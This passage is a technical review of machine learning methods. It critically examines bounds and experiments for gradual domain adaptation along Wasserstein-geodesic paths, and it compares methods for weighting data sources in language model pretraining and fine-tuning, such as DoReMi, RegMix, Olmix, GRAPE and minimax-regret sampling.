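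A path from source to target can't be shorter than the direct distance $D$ between them. It has this length if the domains lie in order along a Wasserstein geodesic, the shortest path in Wasserstein distance. One way to construct a geodesic is to pair source points with target points so that they move as little as possible in total, then slide each source point in a straight line to its partner. With four equal steps, the intermediate domains are the points' positions a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along. The bound is smallest for such a path.

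Wang and colleagues also conclude that some middling number of steps is best. On the geodesic, $T\Delta$ equals $D$ for every $T$, so only the other two terms matter. If we give the last one an unknown constant $a$ and ignore the logarithms, we have to minimise

$$\frac{T}{\sqrt n}+\frac{a}{\sqrt{nT}},$$

which is smallest at $T=(a/2)^{2/3}$. With $n=2{,}500$ and $a=16$, the sum is 0.34 for one step, 0.24 for four and 0.40 for sixteen, so four is best. With $a=1$, the formula gives 0.63, so a single step is best. Changing $n$ doesn't affect the optimum at all.

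Wang and colleagues instead fix a permitted average step size $\Delta_{\max}$. With all constants set to 1, as in He and colleagues' derivation, the best $T$ is again below 1. But the path has to reach the target, so the answer becomes the fewest steps that will do so, $D/\Delta_{\max}$. For a distance of 0.6 and steps of 0.15, that is four steps.

The hidden logarithms could act as a large constant and produce an intermediate optimum, but they also make the bound uninformative. For a three-layer network with 2,000 inputs in each of eight domains, the largest hidden term is about 22 if its constant is 1.

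The bound also gives no reason to adapt the model. It rests on a lemma that any fixed model's errors in two domains differ by at most a constant times the distance between them. Applied to the source and target, the lemma bounds the unadapted source model's target error by $R_{\text{src}}(f_0)$ plus the constant times $D$. The bound for gradual self-training replaces $D$ with the path length, which is at least $D$, and adds further positive terms. Minimising the bound would therefore mean leaving the source model unadapted. In the example of the drifting classes, that model is wrong half of the time, while the gradually trained one is never wrong.

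### Real and generated intermediate domains

Wang and colleagues tested the number of steps on four datasets. They made two from handwritten digits, gradually rotating the digits by up to 60 degrees in one and gradually brightening them in the other by adding up to 1 to pixel values between 0 and 1. The third, Portraits, contains yearbook photographs of American high-school pupils from 1905 to 2013, which the model classifies by gender. The fourth, Cover Type, is a table of forest locations sorted by distance to water, for which the model predicts the type of forest. On all four, the target error first fell and then rose as they added steps, for each value of $n$ they tried. An intermediate number of steps did therefore work best, even though the bound is a poor explanation. Each extra step also added $n$ new inputs, so part of the early improvement may come from having more data.

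Intermediate data is often unavailable, so He et al. generate it along the geodesic with a method called GOAT. It passes the inputs of two neighbouring domains through the first layers of a network, pairs the resulting features to minimise the total transport cost, and blends each pair in stages. Gradual self-training then goes through the blends in order, leaving out the 10% of examples on which the model is least confident at each step. The time needed for exact pairing grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of examples, but an approximation reduces this to roughly the square.

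They compared this with three methods that adapt directly from source to target by matching features or distributions. The rotation in these tests was 45 degrees. The table gives target accuracy in per cent for the best of the three direct methods and the best result from using one to four generated domains in each gap.

| Dataset | Direct matching | Self-training on target | Generated domains only | Two real domains | Two real domains plus generated ones |
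|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 51.6 | 50.3 | 48.5 | 61.6 | 70.3 |
| Brightened digits | 65.8 | 40.5 | 79.1 | 67.6 | 90.3 |
| Portraits | 73.8 | 73.3 | 74.2 | 77.0 | 79.9 |
| Cover Type | 67.0 | 63.0 | 66.5 | 66.9 | 69.8 |

With two real intermediate domains and generated ones between them, gradual self-training beats direct matching by 3 to 25 points, but the direct methods had no access to the real intermediate data. The column with only generated domains is a fairer comparison because both approaches use the same inputs. In that column, gradual self-training is clearly ahead on the brightened digits, about level on Portraits and Cover Type, and probably behind on the rotated digits. Picking the best of four results also slightly overstates its performance.

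Real domains helped more than generated ones on most datasets. Four real domains alone gave 75.5% accuracy on the rotated digits and 82.0% on Portraits. Using both kinds gave up to 86.4% and 83.6%. The brightened digits were the only dataset where generated domains alone (79.1%) did about as well as four real ones (77.4%).

### The shortest path and the right path

A difference between the two digit datasets explains much of this. Brightening adds the same amount to every pixel, so each image moves in a straight line and the data follow the shortest path in pixel space. Rotation moves bright pixels to new positions, and the shortest path doesn't follow that movement. In a row of dark pixels, for example, a single bright one might move from position 1 to position 5. The direct route fades out the pixel at 1 while brightening the one at 5, and has length $\sqrt2\approx1.4$. The real movement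 passes through positions 2, 3 and 4 and has length $4\sqrt2\approx5.7$. Minimising the bound selects the first route, even though halfway along it the image has two faint pixels, at positions 1 and 5, and nothing has moved.

He and colleagues reduce this problem by blending features instead of pixels. On rotated digits with two real domains, blending raw pixels did much worse than blending the output of the second layer, and performance fell again at later layers. The bound can't be used to choose the layer, because they show that moving to another feature space only multiplies some of its terms by a constant, so the developer has to find the right layer by experiment.

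A short path can also move one class into another's position. Suppose class 1 starts at 0 degrees on a circle of radius 1 and class 0 starts opposite it, at 180 degrees. Rotating both by 120 degrees moves class 1 to 120 degrees and class 0 to 300.

The pairing with the least total distance ignores labels and sends each source class to the nearest target class. For class 1 that is the cluster at 300 degrees, which is 1 away, while its true partner is 1.73 away. Gradual self-training along this path runs smoothly at every step but ends with every label wrong. It labels every point correctly if it follows the real rotation in six steps of 20 degrees, although that path is 2.08 long, more than twice the length of the shortest one.

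The bound is still formally correct here, because it uses the distance between joint distributions of inputs and labels, which is 1.73 in the example. Without target labels, He and colleagues have to use the distance between features alone. They justify this by assuming that the relation between features and labels is the same in every domain, and write that the two distances then coincide. The rotating data satisfy this assumption, because no position ever has two different labels, but the distance is 1 for features alone and 1.73 with labels included.

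The minimum-distance pairing is correct in this example as long as the rotation stays below 90 degrees. Results on the rotated digits depend on the size of the gap in a similar way. With no real intermediate domains, the gap is 45 degrees, and adding generated domains lowered accuracy from 50.3% to between 47.2% and 48.5%. With one real intermediate domain, the gaps are 22.5 degrees, and generated domains made no clear difference. With two, the gaps are 15 degrees, and generated domains raised accuracy from 61.6% to as much as 70.3%. He et al. also suspect that a straight path across the whole gap approximates rotation badly.

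They also varied the pairing while keeping the amount of generated data fixed, again with two real domains. Random pairings, which give longer paths, gave no real improvement over using no generated domains. The pairing with the shortest paths did almost as well as the true one, in which each digit is paired with its own rotated copy. This is good evidence that short paths help when the domains are already close. It also suggests that they help because the nearest partner then tends to be the right one.

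Mislabelling also accumulates, so adding more generated domains to a gap eventually stops helping. With four real domains of rotated digits, accuracy was 86.4% with three generated domains per gap and 82.7% with four. On Portraits, accuracy peaked at 83.6% with two per gap and fell to 81.8% with four. The 95% intervals are about two points either way, so the exact peak is uncertain.

Other researchers have proposed different methods for building the path, such as normalising flows in 2022 and gradient flows in 2024. He and colleagues compared their method, GOAT, with CoVi, which mixes source and target images and uses several other training techniques. The two were close on Portraits with four real domains, at 83.6% and 83.1%, but GOAT led by 86.4% to 80.7% on rotated digits. The methods differ in much more than the path, so these results are weak evidence about which path is best.

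### Paths between networks

In *Pave Your Own Path* (Zeng, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), the domains are whole networks, such as the flight connections of American and of Brazilian airports. The task is to classify the nodes, for example by how busy an airport is. The distance between two networks depends on how much their nodes' features and connections differ. The paper's method, GADGET, blends one network into the other along the shortest path under this distance. It gives less weight to pseudo-labels that the model predicts with low confidence.

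With their usual choice of distance and constants set to 1, the bound for $T$ equal steps is

$$R_{\text{tgt}}(f_T)\le R_{\text{src}}(f_0)+\delta T+\frac{D^2}{T},$$

where $\delta$ limits how much the predictions change in each retraining. This has a clear optimum at $T=D/\sqrt\delta$. For $D=0.6$ and $\delta=0.04$ it is three steps.

| Steps | Retraining term | Distance term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
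| 1 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

The optimum depends on an assumption that ordinary losses violate. The distance term shrinks with more steps because Zeng and colleagues assume that the loss changes by at most a constant times the square of the change in the model's output. Squared error violates this assumption, although they regard it as mild and name squared error as a loss that satisfies it. If the truth is 0 and the prediction moves from 1 to 0.99, the squared error changes by 0.0199, which is 199 times the squared change in the prediction. The factor rises to 1,999 for a move from 1 to 0.999 and keeps growing as the move shrinks, so no constant is large enough.

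The assumption would also make adaptation pointless. A model that never changes has $\delta=0$, so we could make the distance term as small as we like by imagining more steps. If the loss instead changes in proportion to the distance, as in Wang and colleagues' bound, the distance term is the same for every $T$, and the bound is again smallest with the fewest steps.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Zeng and colleagues combined their path with six adaptation methods and two types of network model, using three steps, and compared each combination with adapting directly. The figures are accuracy differences in percentage points.

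| Data | Average gain | Largest gain | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airports | 6.8 | 26.3 | −1.8 |
| Blogs | 3.6 | 15.0 | −2.5 |
| Co-authors | 3.4 | 9.8 | −1.8 |
| Simulated networks | 36.5 | 48.0 | 16.7 |

More than 90% of the combinations on real data improved. The gains were largest on simulated networks, where Zeng and colleagues built in large shifts and direct adaptation often did little better than guessing. With no shift, the gradual method did worse than direct adaptation, as expected if each round of self-labelling adds some errors. On the simulated data, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of steps increased, and three steps were best overall.

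To check the path, they measured distances between the generated networks and found them almost perfectly proportional to the networks' positions along it. This confirms that the path is a geodesic in the chosen distance, but not that a geodesic is the best path to train on. On the airport data, accuracy was lower when the distance counted only features or only connections, even though each of these distances also defines a shortest path.

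### What a few target labels can add

He and colleagues suggest choosing the number of generated domains by treating the model's most confident target predictions as true labels. This check can detect a model that has become erratic, but not one that has confidently swapped two classes. In the circle example, the model that followed the shortest path would get a perfect score on this check. Labels for a handful of real target cases would reveal its error, and would also have distinguished the shifted feature from the reflected one in the 2019 counterexample.

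Target labels can go into training as well. Ben-David and colleagues minimise a weighted error, with weight $\alpha$ on the labelled target examples and $1-\alpha$ on the source examples. For any model, the true weighted error differs from the target error by at most

$$(1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac12 d+\lambda\right).$$

With a half-distance of 0.20 and $\lambda=0.05$, this is 0.25 with only source data ($\alpha=0$) and 0.10 at $\alpha=0.6$. At $\alpha=1$ it is zero, but then the model learns only from the few target examples and may overfit them. The best weight depends on the distance and on how many examples each domain supplies. In Ben-David and colleagues' sentiment classification experiments, intermediate weights did better than using only source data, using only target data, or weighting every example equally.

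## Weighting data sources when training language models

Developers of language models must also weight their data, but they combine dozens of sources and have no single target domain. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in web pages, books, code and research papers. A training run can process a limited number of tokens, so a larger share for code leaves less for everything else. Testing a mixture means training a model on it, which takes a lot of compute.

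Some methods choose the weights by finding the source on which a small model lags furthest behind. Others train many small models on different mixtures and predict which mixture will give a large model the best average performance.

### DoReMi step by step

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) took the worst-case approach in *DoReMi*. They worked with The Pile, an 800-gigabyte public collection of text from 22 sources, whose makers had set the default weights by judgement. The method has four steps:

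1. Train a reference model with 280 million parameters on the default mixture.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, with group DRO. The losses are excess losses over the reference model, so that a source doesn't gain weight merely because its text is hard to predict.
3. Average the source weights over all 200,000 steps of this run and discard the proxy.
4. Train a model with 8 billion parameters in the ordinary way on text sampled with the averaged weights.

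The two small models took 8% of the computation needed for the large one.

The second step updates the weights using an upper bound on the average excess loss. The group DRO update requires nonnegative losses, so Xie and colleagues set any negative excess loss on a token to zero before averaging. Suppose the proxy's loss is 0.4 higher than the reference model's on one token and 0.6 lower on another. The average excess loss is −0.1, but the clipped average is 0.2. A source can therefore gain weight even though the proxy predicts it better than the reference model.

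The new weights raised the share of Pile-CC, a broad collection of web pages, from 11% to 61%, and cut the share of arXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. On five question-answering and text-completion tasks, with one worked example in each prompt, average accuracy rose by 6.5 percentage points. The model took 75,000 steps to match the accuracy that a model trained on the default mixture reached after 200,000. It also had a lower loss than the default model on all 22 sources, including the 13 that had been given less weight.

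Xie and colleagues varied the small models and found that the size of the gain depended heavily on them. Each row below the first is for an 8-billion-parameter model trained using the data weights from step 3.

| Size of the small models | Average accuracy (%) | Average loss over sources | Largest loss over sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default weights | 20.03 | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| 70 million | 21.11 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
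| 150 million | 22.51 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| 280 million | 26.56 | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| 1 billion | 22.35 | 1.54 | 1.58 |

Every model size raised accuracy, but three of the four raised it by only 1 to 2.5 points. The weights also varied with model size. With 1-billion-parameter models, Pile-CC got 12% and OpenWebText2, another collection of web pages, got 33%. On a second corpus with eight sources, one round of DoReMi gave about the same accuracy as equal weights. A second round, which used the first round's weights as the reference mixture, matched weights that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

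### Why a worst-case objective improved the average

DoReMi discards the proxy, so the proxy's robustness can't explain the higher average accuracy. At 1 billion parameters, the largest loss over the sources was 2.11 for the proxy, 1.94 for a model trained normally on the default mixture, and 1.92 for a model trained normally with the averaged source weights. DoReMi is therefore better understood as a way to find a mixture than as a way to train a robust model.

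Giving weight to whichever source has the largest loss does not help either. When Xie and colleagues tried this with 280-million-parameter models, without a reference model, the largest loss on any source rose from 2.39 to 2.66 and the average rose from 2.32 to 2.62. When they used excess loss, the amount by which a model's loss exceeds the reference model's, the largest and average losses fell from the same starting values to 2.19 and 2.13 respectively.

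A more likely explanation is that the default weights wasted data, so both the average and the worst case could improve. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with three sources, a vocabulary of three tokens and 500 training tokens. The first source always produces the same token. The second produces the three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third produces them equally often. The model starts by assuming that all tokens are equally likely. After $n$ tokens from a source, the expected squared error of its estimated probabilities is

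$$\frac{nH+\Delta}{(n+1)^2},$$

where $H$ measures how unpredictable the source is and $\Delta$ how far the starting assumption is from the truth. For the third source $\Delta$ is zero, so the model needs no data from it, and any data only adds noise. In a simulation, DoReMi gave the three sources 39%, 61% and 0%. The table shows the resulting errors, multiplied by 10,000, together with those of the split that minimises the average error.

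| Shares of the three sources | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in source 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.2 | 27.3 | 39.5 | 22.4 |
| DoReMi: 39%, 61%, 0% | 0.2 | 15.0 | 0 | 5.1 |
| Lowest average: 16%, 84%, 0% | 1.0 | 10.9 | 0 | 4.0 |

DoReMi lowers both the largest error and the average by moving tokens away from a source that doesn't need them. The last split lowers both further, though it somewhat raises the error on source 1. DoReMi compares losses, not these squared errors, so it isn't designed to find that split. A worst-case rule can thus greatly improve the average when the starting weights are poor, even if another split would improve it more.

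The example leaves out that training on one real source can also improve a model's performance on others. DoReMi cut Wikipedia's share of the training data from 9% to 7%, yet accuracy on TriviaQA, whose questions draw on Wikipedia, rose from 24.6% to 34.9%.

### Equal shares as a baseline

The default weights of The Pile may have been a weak baseline. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared DoReMi and three other methods with stratified sampling, which gives every source an equal share and needs no extra training. They trained 160-million-parameter models with each method on six combinations of sources from SlimPajama, a public corpus, and measured average test perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if ten tokens were equally likely to come next.

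None of the four methods beat equal shares on all six combinations, and in the worst case perplexity was 6.9 points higher. To explain this, Chen, Hu and colleagues show that three of the methods, including DoReMi, behave as if they were minimising the average loss under the rule

$$L_i^{\text{next}}=L_i-b\sum_j A_{ij}\,p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of source $j$, $b$ is a scale factor, and $A_{ij}$ measures how much training on source $j$ lowers the loss on source $i$. In DoReMi's version, $A_{ij}$ is zero unless $i=j$, so training on one source has no effect on any other.

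Suppose that a round of training on web text lowers the loss on web text by 0.20 and on forum posts by 0.15, while a round on forum posts lowers the loss on forum posts by 0.25 and on web text by 0.02. The round on web text lowers the total loss by 0.35, and the round on forum posts lowers it by 0.27. A rule that considers only how much training on each source lowers the loss on that same source ranks forum posts higher.

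The linear rule fitted real training runs well. The methods went wrong because they used poor values for $A_{ij}$, and those with values further from the fitted ones tended to do worse against equal shares. Chen, Hu and colleagues' own method, also called Aioli, estimates the values during training from the shares and losses so far. It beat equal shares on all six combinations, but only by 0.27 points on average.

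These tests don't contradict the DoReMi results. Most of the combinations had only two or three sources, for which equal shares are a reasonable choice. In The Pile, by contrast, equal shares would make emails from one company, Enron, 4.5% of the training data. The tests also measured average perplexity, so they don't show whether DoReMi protected the weakest source.

### Predicting the average from small runs

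*RegMix* (2024) chooses a data mixture without using a worst-case objective. It trains 512 very small models on different random mixtures of sources from The Pile, then fits a regression model to predict validation loss from each source's share of the mixture. A search finds the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. The method assumes that the ranking of mixtures is the same for small and large models.

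Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) studied how to carry out these steps in *Olmix*, which they developed for Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. For $m$ sources, they recommend at least $3(m+1)$ small runs, which is 75 for 24 sources. They fit a separate curve $\hat f_i(p)$ to predict the loss on each of $n$ tasks from the shares $p$, then minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat f_i(p)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad p_j\le\frac{kN_j}{R}.$$

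The second term penalises departures from the natural shares $p_0$, which are proportional to the amount of text in each source. The constraint ensures that training uses no text more than $k$ times, where $N_j$ is the number of tokens available from source $j$ and $R$ is the total number needed. If a run needs as many tokens as the corpus contains and 5% of the corpus is code, a mixture with 40% code would use the code eight times.

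Without the penalty, the solver found the mixture with the lowest predicted loss, but the model trained on that mixture was not the best. Setting $\lambda=0.05$ raised the predicted loss but lowered the actual loss. Exact minimisation exploits errors in the prediction, just as minimising a bound can exploit its looseness. The small models must also be large enough to rank mixtures much as larger models do. The rank correlation with 1-billion-parameter models was about 0.9 for models with at least 15 million parameters, but fell to 0.73 for models with 1 million.

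Chen, Murray and colleagues then followed a project in which the set of sources changed five times and ended at 64. Models with 1 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, did 11.6% better on average with their mixtures than with natural shares. One mixture matched the final performance of natural shares in a third of the steps. The comparison is with natural shares, so it doesn't show how a worst-case method would have done on the same sources.

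### Oscillating weights

Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* and found that DoReMi's weights oscillate sharply during training. A language model usually sees each text only once, so the measured excess losses are noisy, and averaging out the noise takes a long run. Xie and colleagues had reported that the weights settle after about 50,000 steps, but they had smoothed the curves first.

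The averaging also makes the result depend on the length of the run. Suppose a source has a weight of 0.6 for the first 50,000 steps and 0.1 afterwards. Its average weight is 0.225 in a run of 200,000 steps but 0.35 in a run of 100,000.

Yuan and colleagues replace the single set of weights with a probability distribution over possible weights. A small network predicts this distribution from the current loss on each source, and they train the network to lower the average loss on validation text rather than a worst-case loss. The final weights are the mean of the distribution. This method gave much smoother weights and used about 1% of DoReMi's computation.

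They tested the mixtures by training 1-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens and averaging accuracy over 13 benchmarks. One test used 17 sources from The Pile, and a more specialised one used only GitHub code and the Enron emails.

| Choice of weights | 17 sources | GitHub and Enron |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 45.75 | 37.72 |
| DoReMi | 47.94 | 38.18 |
| RegMix | 48.22 | 33.15 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 48.50 | 38.35 |

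On 17 sources, the three automatic methods were within 0.6 points of each other. Another model, apparently trained on Pile-CC alone, scored 47.83, so most of the gain over the hand-set weights may come simply from using more web text. DoReMi's shares of 61% for Pile-CC and 7% for Wikipedia match the ones Xie and colleagues published. If Yuan and colleagues reused those weights, DoReMi's score doesn't reflect how much a new run might vary.

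In the specialised test, RegMix did worse than weights set by hand. The ranking of the sources reversed when the amount of data grew tenfold, so small runs led RegMix to the wrong mixture. DoReMi doesn't depend on that ranking and came within 0.2 points of the best score.

### Favouring the slowest task

DoReMi balances the sources a model trains on, but users care about the tasks it performs. Fan, Glarou and Jaggi (2025), in *GRAPE*, therefore treat the two separately. For each target task they measure the relative improvement in one training step,

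$$r_i=\frac{L_i(\theta_t)-L_i(\theta_{t+1})}{L_i(\theta_t)},$$

and look for the source shares that make the smallest $r_i$ as large as possible. Every 100 steps, the algorithm gives more weight to the tasks that are improving most slowly. It then raises the share of any source whose gradient points in a similar direction to the gradients of those tasks. With seven sources and six tasks, this adds about 15% to the gradient computations.

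Fan and colleagues trained models with 125 million and 700 million parameters and ran the baselines themselves. They report that GRAPE did better than equal shares on six reasoning benchmarks. It also improved language modelling in eight languages with little text when choosing among sources in more widely used languages. GRAPE beat DoGE, the most informative baseline, which also compares gradients but weights all tasks equally. This suggests that favouring tasks that improve slowly helps. At the smaller size, GRAPE also beat RegMix.

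However, slow improvement doesn't always mean that a task has been neglected. If one task's loss falls from 2.00 to 1.98 and another's from 0.50 to 0.49, the first has improved by 1% and the second by 2%, so the algorithm increases the first task's weight. But if 1.90 of the first task's loss is unavoidable, that step removed a fifth of its avoidable loss. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the proof of the algorithm's convergence assumes strongly convex losses, which language models don't have.

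### Mixtures for fine-tuning

After this initial training, called pretraining, developers train the model further on example answers, human preferences or rewards. This stage uses much less data, so researchers can test more mixtures. *CAUSALMIX* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter model 512 times on different mixtures of coding, instruction following, mathematics, factual knowledge and safety data. It then estimated how changing the proportions affects average benchmark performance, given the difficulty and quality of the available data.

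One version of CausalMix turns the estimated effects directly into mixture shares. The other scores 100,000 random mixtures and averages the best 100. Tang and colleagues reran DoReMi and RegMix on their own data. The table gives average scores for models with 0.5 billion parameters, with separate averages for the development benchmarks and other benchmarks. CausalMix used the development benchmarks to choose its mixtures.

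| Mixture | 100,000 examples, development | 100,000 examples, other | 400,000 examples, development | 400,000 examples, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 27.03 | 24.43 | 30.51 | 24.71 |
| RegMix | 27.28 | 26.24 | 26.82 | 26.07 |
| DoReMi | 29.74 | 24.12 | 30.29 | 25.69 |
| CausalMix, direct | 29.91 | 23.42 | 33.41 | 24.26 |
| CausalMix, search | 27.85 | 25.90 | 30.71 | 26.93 |

The direct version of CausalMix had the highest score on the development benchmarks but did worse than equal shares on the others. With a 7-billion-parameter model and 800,000 examples, the search version scored 62.28 on the development benchmarks, compared with 60.02 for equal shares, but 47.98 on the rest, compared with 49.55. Predicting an average score therefore works well only if the tasks being averaged resemble the ones the model will be used for. DoReMi's lead over equal shares on the development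 benchmarks disappeared with more data.

### Sampling the source that is currently worst

Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, change the mixture during training instead of fixing it in advance. At each step, their algorithm picks one source, draws a batch from it and takes an ordinary gradient step. It sees the loss only for that source, so its information about the others goes out of date. For each source it keeps a running average of past losses, in which recent ones count more, and a discounted count $N_k$ of how often it has picked the source. All counts shrink by a factor $\beta$ at each step, and the count of the chosen source then increases by 1. The next source is the one with the largest value of

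$$\hat\mu_k+\frac{c}{\sqrt{N_k}},$$

where $\hat\mu_k$ is the running average and $c$ controls how much the algorithm explores.

Suppose $c=0.2$, $\beta=0.9$, and two sources each have a count of 4, with average losses of 1.00 and 0.95. Their scores are 1.10 and 1.05, so the algorithm picks the first. If it doesn't pick the second for ten steps, the second source's count falls to 1.4 and its score rises to 1.12. If the first source's score is still 1.10, the algorithm then picks the second source and remeasures its loss, which may have changed.

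The regret in the paper's title is not regret in the sense used so far. It adds up, over $T$ steps, the gap between the model's largest source loss and the smallest achievable one:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_k R_k(\theta_t)-T\,\min_\theta\max_k R_k(\theta).$$

For convex losses and $K$ sources, Zang and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most of order $K^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof balances two errors that depend on the learning rate $\eta$. Slow learning contributes about $1/\eta$, while learning so fast that the algorithm can't track the changing losses contributes about $\eta^{1/3}K^{1/3}T$. The two are equal at $\eta=K^{-1/4}T^{-3/4}$. For three sources, ignoring constants, the bound on average regret per step is about 0.23 after 1,000 steps and 0.12 after 16,000. No algorithm with the same information can guarantee a better rate of regret. Language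 models' losses aren't convex, so the theorem is only a guide in practice.

The identity of the worst source changed often. Zang and colleagues counted an average of 41 changes per 1,000 steps in supervised training on example answers, 31 in training on human preferences and 20 in reinforcement learning. The counts varied widely between runs, from 3 to 124 in supervised training, and some of the changes probably reflect noise.

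They ran the comparisons on models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy in per cent for equal shares and for their method, first on the weakest source or benchmark and then on average.

| Training and model | Lowest, equal shares | Lowest, worst-source | Average, equal shares | Average, worst-source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.15 | 28.52 | 39.36 | 37.89 |
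| Supervised, Llama3.1-8B | 22.07 | 24.22 | 25.98 | 25.29 |
| Preferences, Qwen2.5-3B | 76.76 | 79.33 | 80.53 | 81.59 |
| Preferences, Llama3.2-3B | 73.79 | 77.42 | 81.06 | 81.88 |
| Reinforcement, puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.89 | 21.81 | 28.98 | 28.74 |
| Reinforcement, common sense, GLM4-9B | 77.91 | 84.88 | 84.08 | 87.74 |

The lowest accuracy rose in every row. In supervised training, the average fell for all three models tested. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average covers two benchmarks, so if the same benchmark was weaker under both methods, it gained 1.4 points and the other lost 4.3. In that case, the method would give more correct answers overall only if more than three quarters of use relied on the weaker skill. In preference training and on the common-sense questions, the average rose for every model, so there was no such trade-off.

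Some of the gains may be partly due to chance. The two lowest scores for GLM4-9B correspond to 67 and 73 correct answers out of 86, and with so few questions the standard error is more than four points. The result for Qwen2.5-3B is more reliable, because the method did better in all three pairs of runs, by 2.6 points on average.

Zang and colleagues' algorithm uses raw losses and rewards, so it could keep choosing a source on which the model can't improve. Another method, AutoMixAlign, trains a specialist model on each source and uses excess loss, the amount by which the main model's loss exceeds the specialist's. On Qwen2.5-3B, the better of its two versions had a lowest accuracy of 80.25%, compared with 79.33% for Zang and colleagues' method. The two methods were level on Llama3.2-3B. Excess loss therefore had at most a small advantage, and it requires training the specialists. Zang and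 colleagues' method took 21.94 seconds per step, compared with 21.90 for equal shares. Fixed weights did best on Llama3.2-3B, with a lowest accuracy of 80.24%, but did worse than equal shares on Qwen2.5-3B.

### Worst source or predicted average

For pretraining, the evidence favours predicting the average if the developer has benchmarks that resemble real use and can do dozens of small runs. DoReMi's large gain in 2023 was measured against weights set by judgement, and later comparisons show little or no advantage. DoReMi is still useful when nobody knows the tasks in advance, or when small runs rank the mixtures wrongly, as in the test with code and emails. Any comparison should also include equal shares, since they take no effort to set.

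Worst-source sampling has worked better in preference training and reinforcement learning, where it raised the lowest accuracy and often the average too. It adds almost no computation to training, so a developer can train one model with it and another with equal shares, then compare the results on every source.

A developer can also combine the two approaches. Chen, Murray and colleagues' method predicts the loss on each task separately, so a developer could use the same small runs to minimise the largest predicted loss instead of the average. Subtracting the lowest predicted loss on each task first would give a minimax-regret version. But a maximum is harder to estimate than an average, so a reliable estimate would probably need more small runs per source.
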